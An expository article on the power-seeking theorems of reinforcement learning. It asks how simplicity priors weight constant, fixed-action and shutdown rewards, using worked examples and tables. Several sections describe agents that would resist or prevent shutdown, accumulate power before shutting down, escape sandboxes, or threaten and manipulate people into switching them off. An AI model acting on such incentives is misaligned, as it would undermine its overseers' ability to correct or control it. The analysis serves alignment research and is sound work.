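# Constant, fixed-action and shutdown rewards among the simplest reward functions

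## Reward functions, simplicity priors and the claim about keeping options open

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, an agent learns how to act from a numerical signal called the reward. A reward function assigns a reward to each state of the agent's surroundings, or to each combination of state and action. Given a reward function, one can work out what an agent would do if it collected as much reward as possible. The power-seeking theorems, a small group of mathematical results published since 2015, cover whole families of reward functions at once. According to these theorems, the best course under most reward functions is to keep options open and avoid dead ends.

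Some of the shortest reward functions do not fit that pattern. For example, one that gives the same reward whatever the agent does provides no reason to prefer any action. How much such exceptions matter depends on how reward functions are weighted. A plain count treats them all alike, but some writers on the goals of future AI systems prefer to give simple ones more weight, in which case a few very short reward functions could outweigh a vast number of long ones.

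### Markov decision processes, returns and ties

The usual setting is the Markov decision process. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule and a reward function r(s, a). At each step the agent observes the state s, takes an action a, receives the reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state. The transition rule gives the probability of each new state, which depends only on the current state and action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions.

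*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) explains its ideas with a household robot that cleans some rooms and skips others. Suppose such a robot starts in the hall and has three actions: go to the kitchen, go to the bedroom, or switch itself off. It has the same three actions in the kitchen and the bedroom, where choosing its current room means staying there. It can't return to the hall, and once it is off, every action leaves it off. The process therefore has four states: hall, kitchen, bedroom and off.

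Now let the reward be 1 for every step the robot spends in the kitchen and 0 for every other step. Comparing policies requires a single number for a whole stream of rewards, called the return. The discounted return is the sum of all the rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, going straight to the kitchen and staying there yields 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. Passing through the bedroom first loses the 0.9 term and yields 8.1, while switching off yields 0.

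The discount factor also determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives this horizon as 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is about 10 for the robot and 20 for an agent with γ = 0.95.

The average return is the long-run reward per step, without discounting. The detour through the bedroom doesn't lower it, since both routes end with a reward of 1 at every step. Belomestny and colleagues define the average on the assumption that each policy settles into a single long-run pattern wherever the agent starts. An off state breaks this assumption, because a robot that starts there stays there, but one can still compute the average separately for each starting state.

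A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. Belomestny and colleagues note that some optimal policy always looks only at the current state, so an agent gains nothing by remembering its past. There may well be several optimal policies, as in the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Recycling Robot in Reinforcement Learning*, an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook. The robot can search, wait or recharge, and it must be rescued if its battery runs out. When the reward for needing a rescue is zero instead of a penalty, searching and recharging are both optimal at low battery.

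The coincidence that matters most for the power-seeking theorems is a tie, in which the power-seeking action and its alternative are both optimal. In these theorems, the power-seeking action is the one that leaves more final outcomes reachable. For the cleaning robot in the hall, that action is going to a room, because it can then still end up in the kitchen, in the bedroom or off. If it switches off instead, only one outcome remains.

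The off state is an absorbing state, which lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh describe as one that the agent cannot leave. The notes distinguish this from a terminating state, which ends the episode. Theorists often model a terminating state as an absorbing one. For example, *On the convergence of projective-simulation-based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes* (2019) treats the end of an episode as a state that leads back to itself with probability 1 and gives zero reward.

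The reward of 0 for being off is a convention, and it affects which policy is optimal. If the cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it is running and 0 when it is off, an optimal robot never switches off. If it gets −1 for every step it is running and still gets 0 when it is off, an optimal robot switches off at once. Subtracting the same amount from every reward would normally leave the optimal policies unchanged, but here 2 was subtracted only from the reward for running.

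Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general result about death for an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly. If rewards are never negative and some action has a non-zero value, the agent avoids any action certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it seeks death. They also showed that an agent whose observations stop behaves like one that enters an absorbing state with reward 0, so a designer who doesn't specify a reward for death has implicitly set it to 0.

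### Weighing reward functions by simplicity

Even the four-state robot has infinitely many possible reward functions, so a claim about what is typical among them requires a way to weight them. Legg and Hutter faced the same problem when they defined intelligence as success across all computable environments. No uniform distribution exists over an infinite list, so some environments must get more weight than others. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler ones.

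Their measure is Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. The results of a trillion coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a trillion, since no program much shorter than the string will reproduce it. For a reward function R, K(R) is the length of the shortest program that takes a state (or a state and action) and returns the reward.

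Program length depends on the programming language, so the definition must specify a reference machine, the language or universal computer used to measure length. If a program of length c lets a new machine imitate the old one, switching to the new machine raises no object's complexity by more than c bits. Legg and Hutter expect c to be small for any reasonable machine, and a small constant makes little difference for objects with long descriptions. It can matter a great deal for objects whose whole description takes a few bits. An extra 10 bits divides an object's weight by 1,024, and the reward functions at issue are among the shortest.

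The weight is 2^−K(R), so each extra bit of description halves it. Legg and Hutter justify this by noting that each bit has two possible values. If a coin flip decides each bit of a program, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^−n. No program can be the beginning of another, because otherwise it would be unclear where a program ends. Under this rule the weights add up to at most 1.

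The weights generally add up to less than 1, partly because some coin-flip programs never finish and partly because K counts only the shortest program for each function. Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities. If the total were 1/4, for example, a reward function with weight 1/16 would have probability 1/4. This normalisation preserves the ratio between any two reward functions' weights but can raise each one considerably, so the raw weights understate the probabilities. The resulting distribution is a simplicity prior, and the total probability it gives a set of reward functions is the set's simplicity mass. No program computes K exactly, as Legg and Hutter concede of their own measure, so any figure for simplicity mass must rely on bounds or a substitute for K.

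The argument for weighting goals by simplicity begins with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter give the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, as it might appear in an intelligence test. Nearly everyone continues with 10, using the rule 2k. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next, but hardly anyone would choose it.

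That is an argument about hypotheses, and Legg and Hutter apply it to environments. Since the environment produces the reward in their framework, a weight on environments is indirectly a weight on goals, but the two weightings can differ. They describe a very complex world in which the reward is always at its maximum, whatever the agent does. Every policy is optimal there, including doing nothing, yet the world has a tiny weight because the weight depends on the complexity of the whole world. A simplicity prior over reward functions holds the world fixed and measures only the complexity of the reward rule, and "always give the maximum" is about as short as a rule can be.

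Applying Occam's razor to an AI system's goals takes further argument. One argument is that a person has to write the reward function or a training process has to produce it, and long arbitrary rules seem unlikely to come from either. Another is that an observer who does not know an agent's goal needs some prior, and a uniform prior over all assignments of numbers to states puts nearly all its weight on rules that nobody would specify. However, designers do not generate programs at random. They try to pick a reward function that does something useful, and a useful reward function need not be short. A simplicity prior is best taken as a rough first guess about goals. It is more plausible than treating every rule as equally likely, but it falls short of describing how goals arise.

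### What "most" means, and what it leaves open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open tends to be optimal for most reward functions. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all versions of it produced by permuting which state gets which reward. "Most" means that in at least half of every orbit, the power-seeking action is optimal whenever its alternative is. They derive a similar tendency to avoid shutdown for agents that maximise average reward.

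The claim holds for most reward functions but not all. Skalse and colleagues, citing earlier work by Leike and others, point out that for any desired behaviour, whether or not it seeks power, some reward function makes that behaviour optimal. Turner and Tadepalli, who later extended the results to agents that are not optimal, summarise the original finding by saying that most reward functions "have an optimal policy which seeks power". This wording allows for ties, in which a reward function also has optimal policies that do not seek power.

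In the cleaning robot example, the reward for being in the kitchen has an orbit of four reward functions, one for each state that could have the reward of 1. If that state is the kitchen or the bedroom, an optimal robot ends up in that room. If it is the off state, the robot ends up off. If it is the hall, which the robot leaves on its first move and never returns to, every choice is equally good. Two members of the orbit therefore favour staying on, one favours switching off, and one favours neither.

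This count treats all members equally, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, adding that some may be more likely than others to be specified in practice. A simplicity prior instead gives more weight to members that take fewer bits to write. If, on some reference machine, the reward for being off takes three bits fewer than the reward for either room, it gets eight times the weight of each room's reward and four times the weight of both together. Most of the weight then favors being off, even though most of the members do not. The theorem remains true because it concerns only the count. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad asks how far such results bear on existential risk from AI, and the choice between counting and weighting is one place where the step from theorem to prediction can fail.

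A simplicity prior is most likely to favor reward functions that take very little to describe. A trivial reward gives every policy the same expected return, as a constant reward does in a process that never ends. A fixed-action reward is 1 whenever the agent takes one named action and 0 otherwise. A shutdown reward is given only for being in, or entering, an absorbing state that represents being switched off. Together, these can be called degenerate rewards. Each takes a few symbols to write in an ordinary programming language, and none gives an agent an obvious reason to keep its options open.

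If degenerate rewards hold very little of the simplicity mass, we can ignore them when making a claim about what most simple goals make optimal, but if they hold a large share, the claim may be true only when they are excluded from the prior. So we need to know how much of the mass they hold, and whether there is a principled reason to exclude them or people leave them out because the conclusion looks better without them.

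## What each of the simplest rewards makes optimal

An environment with five states is enough to work out what the degenerate rewards make optimal. The agent starts in state S and has two actions, x and y. At S, x leads to Off, which stands for being switched off, and y leads to a hub H. At H, x leads to A and y leads to B. Off, A and B are absorbing states, where both actions remain available but change nothing.

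Choosing y at S is power-seeking because it leads to H, from which the agent can still reach both A and B, while choosing x leaves only Off. As with the cleaning robot, the agent is at S at step 0, and a reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ. An agent that chooses x is in Off from step 1 onwards. An agent that chooses y is at H at step 1 and in A or B from step 2 onwards.

A reward of 1 at every step has a return of 1/(1 − γ) if it starts at step 0, γ/(1 − γ) if it starts at step 1, and γ²/(1 − γ) if it starts at step 2. When γ = 0.9, these returns are 10, 9 and 8.1. The table compares the best return after each choice at S, with the values for γ = 0.9 in brackets.

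| The reward function pays 1 for | Return after x at S | Return after y at S | Optimal at S |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (zero reward) | 0 | 0 | both |
| every step, Off included | 1/(1 − γ) (10) | 1/(1 − γ) (10) | both |
| taking x, Off included | 1/(1 − γ) (10) | γ/(1 − γ) (9) | x |
| taking x, except in Off | 1 | γ/(1 − γ) (9) | y if γ > 1/2 |
| taking y, Off included | γ/(1 − γ) (9) | 1/(1 − γ) (10) | y |
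| taking y, except in Off | 0 | 1/(1 − γ) (10) | y |
| being in S | 1 | 1 | both |
| being in Off | γ/(1 − γ) (9) | 0 | x |
| being in H | 0 | γ (0.9) | y |
| being in A | 0 | γ²/(1 − γ) (8.1) | y |
| being in B | 0 | γ²/(1 − γ) (8.1) | y |

Among the five rewards for a single state, three make the power-seeking action strictly optimal, one makes shutdown strictly optimal, and the reward for S leaves a tie. The zero and constant rewards also leave ties, so an agent with either one may go to the hub, but only because of how it breaks ties.

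Some of these results depend on discounting. Under the average return, the reward for H leaves a tie, because a single reward for passing through H does not change the long-run average. A reward for x or for y also leaves a tie if actions are still rewarded in Off, because the agent can then earn 1 per step in the long run whatever it chooses at S.

### Rewards for repeating one action

Suppose that actions earn their reward in every state, including Off. An agent rewarded for action x then earns 1 at every step by always choosing x. No policy earns more than 1 per step, so choosing any other action loses reward that the agent can never recover. Always choosing x is therefore the only optimal policy, in this environment and in any other.

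A fixed-action reward makes its action optimal wherever that action leads. Under the reward for x, the agent goes to Off. Under the reward for y, it goes through H to B, making the power-seeking choice at S even though its options are of no use to it. Whether a fixed-action reward favours shutdown depends on which action it rewards. Only one of the cleaning robot's three actions switches it off, so one of its three fixed-action rewards leads to shutdown and the other two keep it in a room.

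The preference is also slight. In the five-state example, the better choice at S yields one step's reward more than the other, whatever the discount factor. This difference is 10% of the total return when γ = 0.9 and 1% when γ = 0.99.

The result for x reverses if the agent earns nothing in Off, which is a natural assumption, since a machine that is off takes no actions. Choosing x at S then earns a single reward of 1. Choosing y earns nothing at step 0, but the agent can then take x at H and keep taking it in A forever, for a return of γ/(1 − γ). This is greater than 1 when γ > 1/2. At γ = 0.9, the return is 9, so the agent goes to the hub.

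A patient agent will accept a much longer detour. If it must go without reward for d steps before it can take x forever, its return is γᵈ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 this beats an immediate reward of 1 for detours of up to 21 steps, and with γ = 0.95 for detours of up to 58. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves more generally that agents satisfying some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause a shutdown button to be pressed or prevent it from being pressed, even when this requires a sacrifice, and that more patient agents will accept greater sacrifices.

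When rewards stop in Off, then, the agent has to keep running to repeat x, as it would for any other task. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The reversal requires that the agent can keep collecting rewards somewhere else. If rewards stop in A and B as well, x returns 1 and y returns γ, so x is optimal again. Likewise, the cleaning robot's "switch off" action always ends its rewards, so the robot can collect at most one, and discounting makes it best to do so at once.

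### Trivial rewards other than constants

Skalse and colleagues call a reward trivial relative to a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same expected return. The reward for being in S is not constant, but it is trivial in this sense because every policy spends exactly one step at S and so has a return of 1.

Whether a reward is trivial depends on the environment and on the set of policies. If every policy in the set chooses y at S, the reward for H is trivial too, because all of them pass through H once. The reward is no longer trivial if the set also includes policies that choose x.

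Work on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, gives a general recipe for trivial rewards. These additions can change which policy is optimal, but Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that one form never does. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from a state s to a state s′, where Φ is any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. They also showed that any other addition may change the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

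If we add a shaping reward to the zero reward, every policy stays optimal, so the shaping reward must be trivial by itself. Writing out its return shows why:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) in the next, and later terms cancel the same way. If the potentials are bounded, discounting shrinks the last remaining term to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, and the agent's choices don't affect its starting state.

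In the five-state example, suppose γ = 0.9, H has a potential of 10, and every other state has a potential of 0. Moving from S to H gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Moving from H to A or B gives a reward of −10 one step later, which is discounted to −9. The total is 0, the same as for going to Off. Potentials can also produce constant rewards and the reward for S. A potential of −10 in every state gives a constant reward of 1, and a potential of −1 at S alone gives the reward for S.

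The reward function built from the potential of 10 at H is trivial at only one discount factor. If the rewards stay at 9 and −10 but γ is 0.8, going to the hub returns 9 − 8 = 1 and y is strictly optimal. If γ is 0.95, it returns 9 − 9.5 = −0.5 and x is strictly optimal. A constant reward in a never-ending process, by contrast, is trivial at every discount factor.

Nearly all trivial rewards are shaping rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when the first can be turned into the second by some combination of adding a shaping reward, multiplying by a positive number, and moving reward among an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability,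 a reward of 1 in one state and −1 in the other has an expected value of 0, so it is equivalent to no reward. Multiplying the zero reward by any number leaves it at zero, so the trivial rewards are those that combine shaping with this kind of redistribution.

In the five-state example, a reward function of state and action consists of ten numbers. Each trivial reward comes from a potential, which consists of five numbers, and different potentials give different reward functions. The trivial rewards therefore form a five-dimensional subspace of a ten-dimensional space. Drawing the ten numbers at random from a continuous distribution would produce a trivial reward with probability zero. A simplicity prior gives trivial rewards positive probability, because it gives some to every rule that a program can express.

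### Constant rewards when the process can end

A constant reward is not trivial if it stops once the agent is off, as in the cleaning robot example. In the five-state example, the return from a constant reward c is then c after taking x at S and c/(1 − γ) after taking y, so a positive c favours the hub, a negative c favours Off, and c = 0 leaves a tie.

A reward of c for every step outside Off equals a constant reward of c at every step, including steps in Off, plus a reward of −c for each step in Off. The constant is trivial, so it doesn't affect how policies rank. A reward of −1 for every step outside Off therefore ranks all policies exactly as a shutdown reward of 1 does. Likewise, a positive constant that stops in Off is equivalent to a penalty for being off. A short rule such as "always give −1" is trivial if the rewards continue after shutdown, and equivalent to a shutdown reward if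 they stop.

The same difficulty affects shaping rewards. If the process stops on reaching Off, the shaping terms no longer fully cancel, and a term with the potential of Off is left over. Suppose Off has a potential of 5 and γ = 0.9. Moving to Off gives the agent 4.5. In a never-ending process, the agent would then lose 0.5 per step, which would cancel the 4.5 after discounting. If the process ends at Off, the agent keeps the 4.5. A shaping reward is trivial in such a process only if Off has a potential of 0.

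A positive constant reward makes it optimal for the agent to keep running, whether or not it has options. If a third action at S led to a locked room, where the agent would keep running but could never do anything else, its return there would be the same as at the hub. The power-seeking action is strictly optimal in the five-state example only because the only alternative is shutdown.

Martin and colleagues describe a similar effect in AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed as a model of general intelligence. AIXI considers all the environments that a very broad class of programs can describe, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Some of these programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can reliably exclude them. As a result, AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret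 the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of its probability of dying.

Death implicitly has a reward of 0 because replacing the shortfall with a death state whose reward is always 0 doesn't change the value of any policy. The replacement adds terms to the formula for that value, but each contains a reward of 0. The value of death therefore stays at 0 when the other rewards shift up or down.

AIXI has to learn about its environment, unlike the agent in the theorems on avoiding and seeking death, and it can only learn from steps that it survives. Each time it survives a risky step, it becomes more confident that the environment is safe, and its estimate of the risk on the path it takes tends to zero. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. With negative rewards, AIXI could therefore survive a risky action repeatedly and come to doubt that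 the action is deadly.

Hutter has since questioned whether the shortfall represents death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that it tends to coincide with a chance of death, and they find it as natural to treat it as ignorance, meaning that some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions. A common remedy is to rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. This removes any chance of death, so a constant reward becomes trivial for AIXI again.

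Wyeth and Hutter also show with a small example that a constant can matter when it is only part of the reward. At every step the agent chooses between a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky action that gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the process before the reward arrives. Their discounting gives the first reward a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. Always choosing the safe action returns 1, and always choosing the risky action returns 2/3. Subtracting the same amount k from both rewards changes these returns to 1 − k and (2 − k)/3, so the risky policy is better once k is more than 1/2. Both rewards are still positive when k is just above 1/2, so a constant can change what is optimal without making any reward negative.

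### When a shutdown reward favours keeping options open

In the table, the reward for being in Off makes x optimal by 9 to 0. In this example, Off is one step away, the attempt to reach it never fails, and nobody turns the agent back on. If any of these conditions changes, a shutdown reward can give the agent a reason to gain options.

If Off and A change places, so that x at S leads to A and x at H leads to Off, the agent can reach Off only through the hub, and the power-seeking action is optimal by 8.1 to 0. Conitzer notes more generally that an agent seeking shutdown may accumulate power as long as it can't shut itself down, possibly in order to become able to.

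Next, suppose the agent can try to shut down at S, but the attempt succeeds only with probability p, and a failure leaves it running in A forever. A switch at the hub H always works. An immediate attempt has an expected return of pγ/(1 − γ), while going to the hub first returns γ²/(1 − γ), so the detour is better whenever γ is greater than p. An agent with γ = 0.9 goes to the hub if the switch at S works less than 90% of the time, and one with γ = 0.99 does so if it works less than 99% of the time.

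This incentive is much weaker if the agent can try again. If a failed attempt leaves the agent at S, and the switch there works half the time, repeated attempts return about 8.18 at γ = 0.9, slightly more than the 8.1 for going to the hub. The one-step detour to H is never worthwhile if the switch at S works at least half the time, however patient the agent is.

The incentive is stronger if shutdown can be reversed. Suppose that someone turns the agent back on with probability ρ in each step after it enters Off, and that it then runs in A forever. Suppose also that the route through H leads to a version of Off that nobody can reverse. The detour is then better whenever ρ > ((1 − γ)/γ)². This threshold is about 1.2% per step for γ = 0.9 and about 1 in 10,000 for γ = 0.99, so even a small chance of a restart makes a patient agent secure its shutdown first.

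These calculations use a reward for being in Off. If the agent were instead rewarded only the first time it entered Off, restarts would not matter, because it would already have received all the reward it could. If every entry were rewarded, restarts would become valuable. An agent that could alternate between S and Off would be rewarded every second step, for a return of about 4.7 at γ = 0.9, compared with 0.9 for shutting down permanently.

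A reward for progress towards shutdown can also keep an agent running. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an agent whose reward function mistakenly rewards steps towards shutdown as well as shutdown itself. Such an agent may keep running so that it can collect the rewards for those steps indefinitely. Their argument rests on an example with three states: a common state with a reward of 0 that takes a long time to leave, an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and a goal state with a reward of M that returns the agent to the common state. If M is 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1% per step, an agent that always moves on towards the goal averages about 0.97 per step. If the reward function mistakenly gives 5 for the intermediate state, that agent averages about 1.03 per step under the mistaken reward, while an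 agent that stays in the intermediate state gets 5. The true reward for staying there is −1 per step.

A shaping reward would avoid this problem. It would reward the agent for approaching the switch and penalize it for each step it waited there, and these rewards and penalties would cancel out over the whole path.

### Shutdown-seeking agents

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, argue for deliberately building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Designers would get useful work from such a system by putting obstacles between it and shutdown and removing them once it had completed tasks for people. They might also keep the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, so that a system that learned to hack would shut itself down instead of using the skill against people. Martin and colleagues had suggested a similar tripwire based on negative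 rewards, but warned that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

These agents are designed to be in the situation where Off lies beyond the hub. Goldstein and Robinson accept that a shutdown-seeking system may need dangerous capabilities to reach its goal. They doubt that it would be more motivated than other systems to acquire them, since such capabilities help with most goals, and they expect it to use them only to shut down.

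Their main argument against further power-seeking concerns what they call entrenchment. A system with the goal of making a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it may keep gathering resources to check. A system that has shut down can't do this. They suggest that it also couldn't falsely believe it had shut down, because any system that has beliefs is still running.

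This argument covers the time after a successful shutdown, but in the calculations above the agent gains options beforehand. Goldstein and Robinson discuss that case in a footnote. A system might disempower humanity first, in case its first attempt at shutdown fails and people prevent it from trying again. They reply that people could block such a plan, so a reasonable attempt at shutdown would be more likely to succeed. In the five-state example, this means that the route through the hub can fail too. If it succeeds with probability q, the detour is better only when γq is greater than p. The reply works well for a weak system, whose q is low, but less well for a system strong enough to expect little resistance, unless shutdown is easily available to it.

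Goldstein and Robinson add that people could let a threatening system shut down, which would raise p. However, this also gives the system a reason to make threats. They recognise that it might manipulate, annoy or frighten people into switching it off, and they propose making misbehaviour a poor way to get shut down. For example, operators could respond with a slow shutdown, reducing the system's computing power until it could no longer cause trouble but was not quite off.

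Conitzer tries to solve the problem by making shutdown the first use of any dangerous capability. The system would run inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. The inner one would be just strong enough that breaking out would be a worrying sign, and a simple shutdown button would be directly outside it. Any dangerous capability would have to give the system a quick way out of the inner sandbox before the system could use it for anything else. In the example, the switch at S must start working before the agent can reach H. Conitzer concedes that this would require designers to anticipate every dangerous capability.

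The wording of the goal also matters. If the goal is to press the button, the system might disconnect the button and press it over and over, or gather resources to make sure the press registered. If the goal is to be off, the system might choose a destructive way of shutting down. Conitzer suggests combining the two, so that the goal is to shut down by pressing the button.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a theorem of Thornley's about agents that can press such a button, leave it alone, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens after a press will reliably press the button, and one that prefers what happens if nobody presses it will reliably prevent pressing. A shutdown reward therefore leads to pressing, and a positive constant reward that stops in Off leads to preventing. An agent with a trivial reward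 has no preference either way, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Fixed-action rewards can fall outside the theorem, which assumes that the agent at the button cares only about what follows its action, not about which action it takes. A reward for pressing the button violates this assumption, and so does a fixed-action reward for any other action available there.

Goldstein and Robinson point out that even an agent that seeks shutdown may oppose people's attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down.

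## What the power-seeking theorems assume about trivial rewards

In the five-state example, more of the single-state rewards favour the hub than favour Off. Turner and colleagues prove that something similar holds for every reward function over states, in any environment with suitable symmetries. The theorem also holds for a constant reward, which gives the agent no reason to go to the hub, but only because of how the theorem counts ties.

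### Counting within an orbit

Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states only, so a reward function for the five-state example is a list of five numbers. Its orbit contains every distinct list made by reordering those numbers. The orbit has 120 lists if all five numbers differ, and five if one state has a reward of 1 and the others have 0.

The comparison within an orbit can be treated as a vote. A reward function counts as a vote for an action if that action is strictly better than its alternative, and as an abstention if the two tie. By the theorem, the power-seeking action gets at least as many votes as its alternative in every orbit. It is therefore optimal for at least half of every orbit, but that half includes ties, where both actions are optimal.

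The proof pairs each reward function that favours shutdown with one that favours the hub. Under the average return, only the final state matters, so the agent compares the reward for Off with the larger of the rewards for A and B. If Off has the highest reward of the three, swapping the rewards for Off and A makes A the highest, and going to the hub becomes strictly optimal. Swapping them again restores the original, so two different reward functions never share a partner. At least as many reward functions in the orbit therefore favour the hub as favour shutdown.

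Exchanging Off with B gives a second partner, which always differs from the first because one has its highest reward in A and the other in B. So at least two thirds of the reward functions that don't tie favour the hub. If the hub led to ten final states instead of two, the share would be at least 10/11. Turner and colleagues leave open whether more such exchanges strengthen the tendency in general.

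The table gives the results for some orbits in the five-state example under the average return.

| Rewards to shuffle | Members of the orbit | Favour the hub | Favour Off | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same for all five states | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 for one state, 0 for four | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 for one state, 0 for four | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 for two states, 0 for three | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| five different rewards | 120 | 80 | 40 | 0 |

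Ties are common in the orbits with few distinct rewards, which are also the ones that take the fewest symbols to describe.

With discounting, the theorem requires the path to Off to have a step-by-step copy among the paths through the hub. The five-state example has no such copy, because the agent reaches Off in one step but needs two to reach A or B. Without a copy, shutdown can be optimal under most assignments of a given set of rewards to the states. For example, if three of the states have rewards of 100, 99 and 50, the other two have −1,000, and γ = 0.9, then 32 of the 60 possible assignments make shutdown strictly optimal and 28 make the hub strictly optimal. Adding a one-step corridor between S and Off makes the theorem hold at every discount factor, because exchanging the corridor with H, and Off with A, then turns the path to Off into a path through the hub.

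### Where the degenerate rewards fall

Permuting a constant reward across the five states leaves it unchanged, so its orbit contains only itself. Constant rewards are the only reward functions over states with this property. The hub and Off are both optimal under a constant reward, so no reward function in the orbit makes one strictly better than the other.

A shutdown reward shares its orbit with the other four single-state rewards. Its power-seeking counterpart is the reward for being in A or, equally, the reward for being in B. Shutdown is still optimal under a shutdown reward. The theorem implies only that such reward functions never outnumber their power-seeking counterparts in the same orbit.

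The reward for being in S is trivial in this environment, but it belongs to the same orbit. Moving its 1 from S to Off gives a shutdown reward, and moving the 1 to A gives a power-seeking one. Only constant rewards stay trivial under every permutation of the states.

Fixed-action rewards fall outside the theorem because they depend on the agent's action as well as its state. Permuting the states does not change a reward of 1 for taking x, since that reward is the same in every state. If the theorem were extended to such rewards by permuting only the states, the reward for x would be the only member of its orbit. It would then be a counterexample, because with discounting it makes shutdown strictly optimal, even in the version with a corridor.

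One way round this is to make the last action part of the state. The five-state example then has eight reachable states: S, H, and two versions each of Off, A and B, depending on whether the agent last took x or y. The reward for x is nonzero in three of the eight states, so its orbit has 56 members. Under the average return, 20 of them favour the hub, 4 favour Off and 32 tie. The reward for x is one of the ties, but with discounting it still favours Off by one step's reward.

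### Ties under different priors

Turner and colleagues also prove that ties between different paths have probability zero under any continuous distribution over reward functions, as trivial rewards do. For example, Off and A tie under the average return only if their rewards are exactly equal. If one draws the five rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, Off has the highest of the three final rewards with probability 1/3, and A or B has it with probability 2/3.

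Under a simplicity prior, ties can have positive probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a prior puts 60% on a constant reward, 10% on the shutdown reward and 15% each on the rewards for A and B. Turner and colleagues define the optimality probability of an action as the chance that at least one optimal policy takes it. Going to the hub then has an optimality probability of 90%, and shutting down has one of 70%. These add up to 160% because the constant reward counts toward both. The probability that going to the hub is strictly optimal is only 30%.

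The theorem covers distributions over reward functions as well as single reward functions. Shuffling a distribution means moving the probability of each reward function to its shuffled version. In at least half of the resulting distributions, the power-seeking action is at least as likely to be optimal as its alternative. If a distribution draws every state's reward independently in the same way, shuffling doesn't change it, so the result applies to it directly. A simplicity prior treats states differently because some take fewer bits to name. For such a prior, the theorem covers the set of shuffled versions but doesn't determine whether the result holds for the original.

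Shuffling also doesn't change the probability of a constant reward. In the illustration, that probability is 60% in every version, and only the remaining 40% can move between Off and the hub.

### Turner's bound for simplicity priors

In 2021 Alexander Turner, the first author of the power-seeking paper, proposed a bound that applies to the simplicity prior itself and not just to its shuffled versions. Let φ be an exchange of states of the kind used in the pairing proof. Let NPS be the set of computable reward functions that select a particular non-power-seeking action, and PS the set of those that make the power-seeking action strictly optimal. The bound is

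P(PS) ≥ 2^−(K(φ) + O(1)) × P(NPS),

where K(φ) is the number of bits needed to describe the exchange and O(1) is a fixed number of bits for the code that applies it.

For any reward function in NPS, a program can compute its partner by applying φ to the state and then running the original reward program on the result. This adds K(φ) + O(1) bits to the program's length, so the partner has at least 2^−(K(φ) + O(1)) times the original's weight. The partners are all in PS and all different, so adding up their weights gives the bound.

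If the extra length is 15 bits, for example, PS has at least 1/32,768 of the probability of NPS. Turner considered the bound very loose. It counts only power-seeking reward functions built by permuting others, although many have short programs of their own, and it uses a single exchange where many would work. In the five-state example, exchanging Off with B instead of A produces a second set of partners, whose weight adds to that of the first. The bound still shows that a reward function need not be contrived to favour power-seeking.

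Reward functions that make both actions optimal are in neither set. Turner acknowledged in a footnote that constant reward functions are computable and make everything optimal, so PS and NPS together do not include every computable reward function. The bound therefore compares the probabilities of the two sets but does not limit how much probability lies outside both. If constants had 99% of the probability, the bound could hold easily while reward functions that make power-seeking strictly optimal had less than 1%.

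Ties also weaken another of his arguments. He wrote that if the bound were close to exact, NPS would far outweigh PS, and the shuffled version of the prior would then favour power-seeking with extremely high probability. That follows only if NPS starts with nearly all the probability. If constant rewards have 60% of the probability, no shuffled version can give PS more than 40%.

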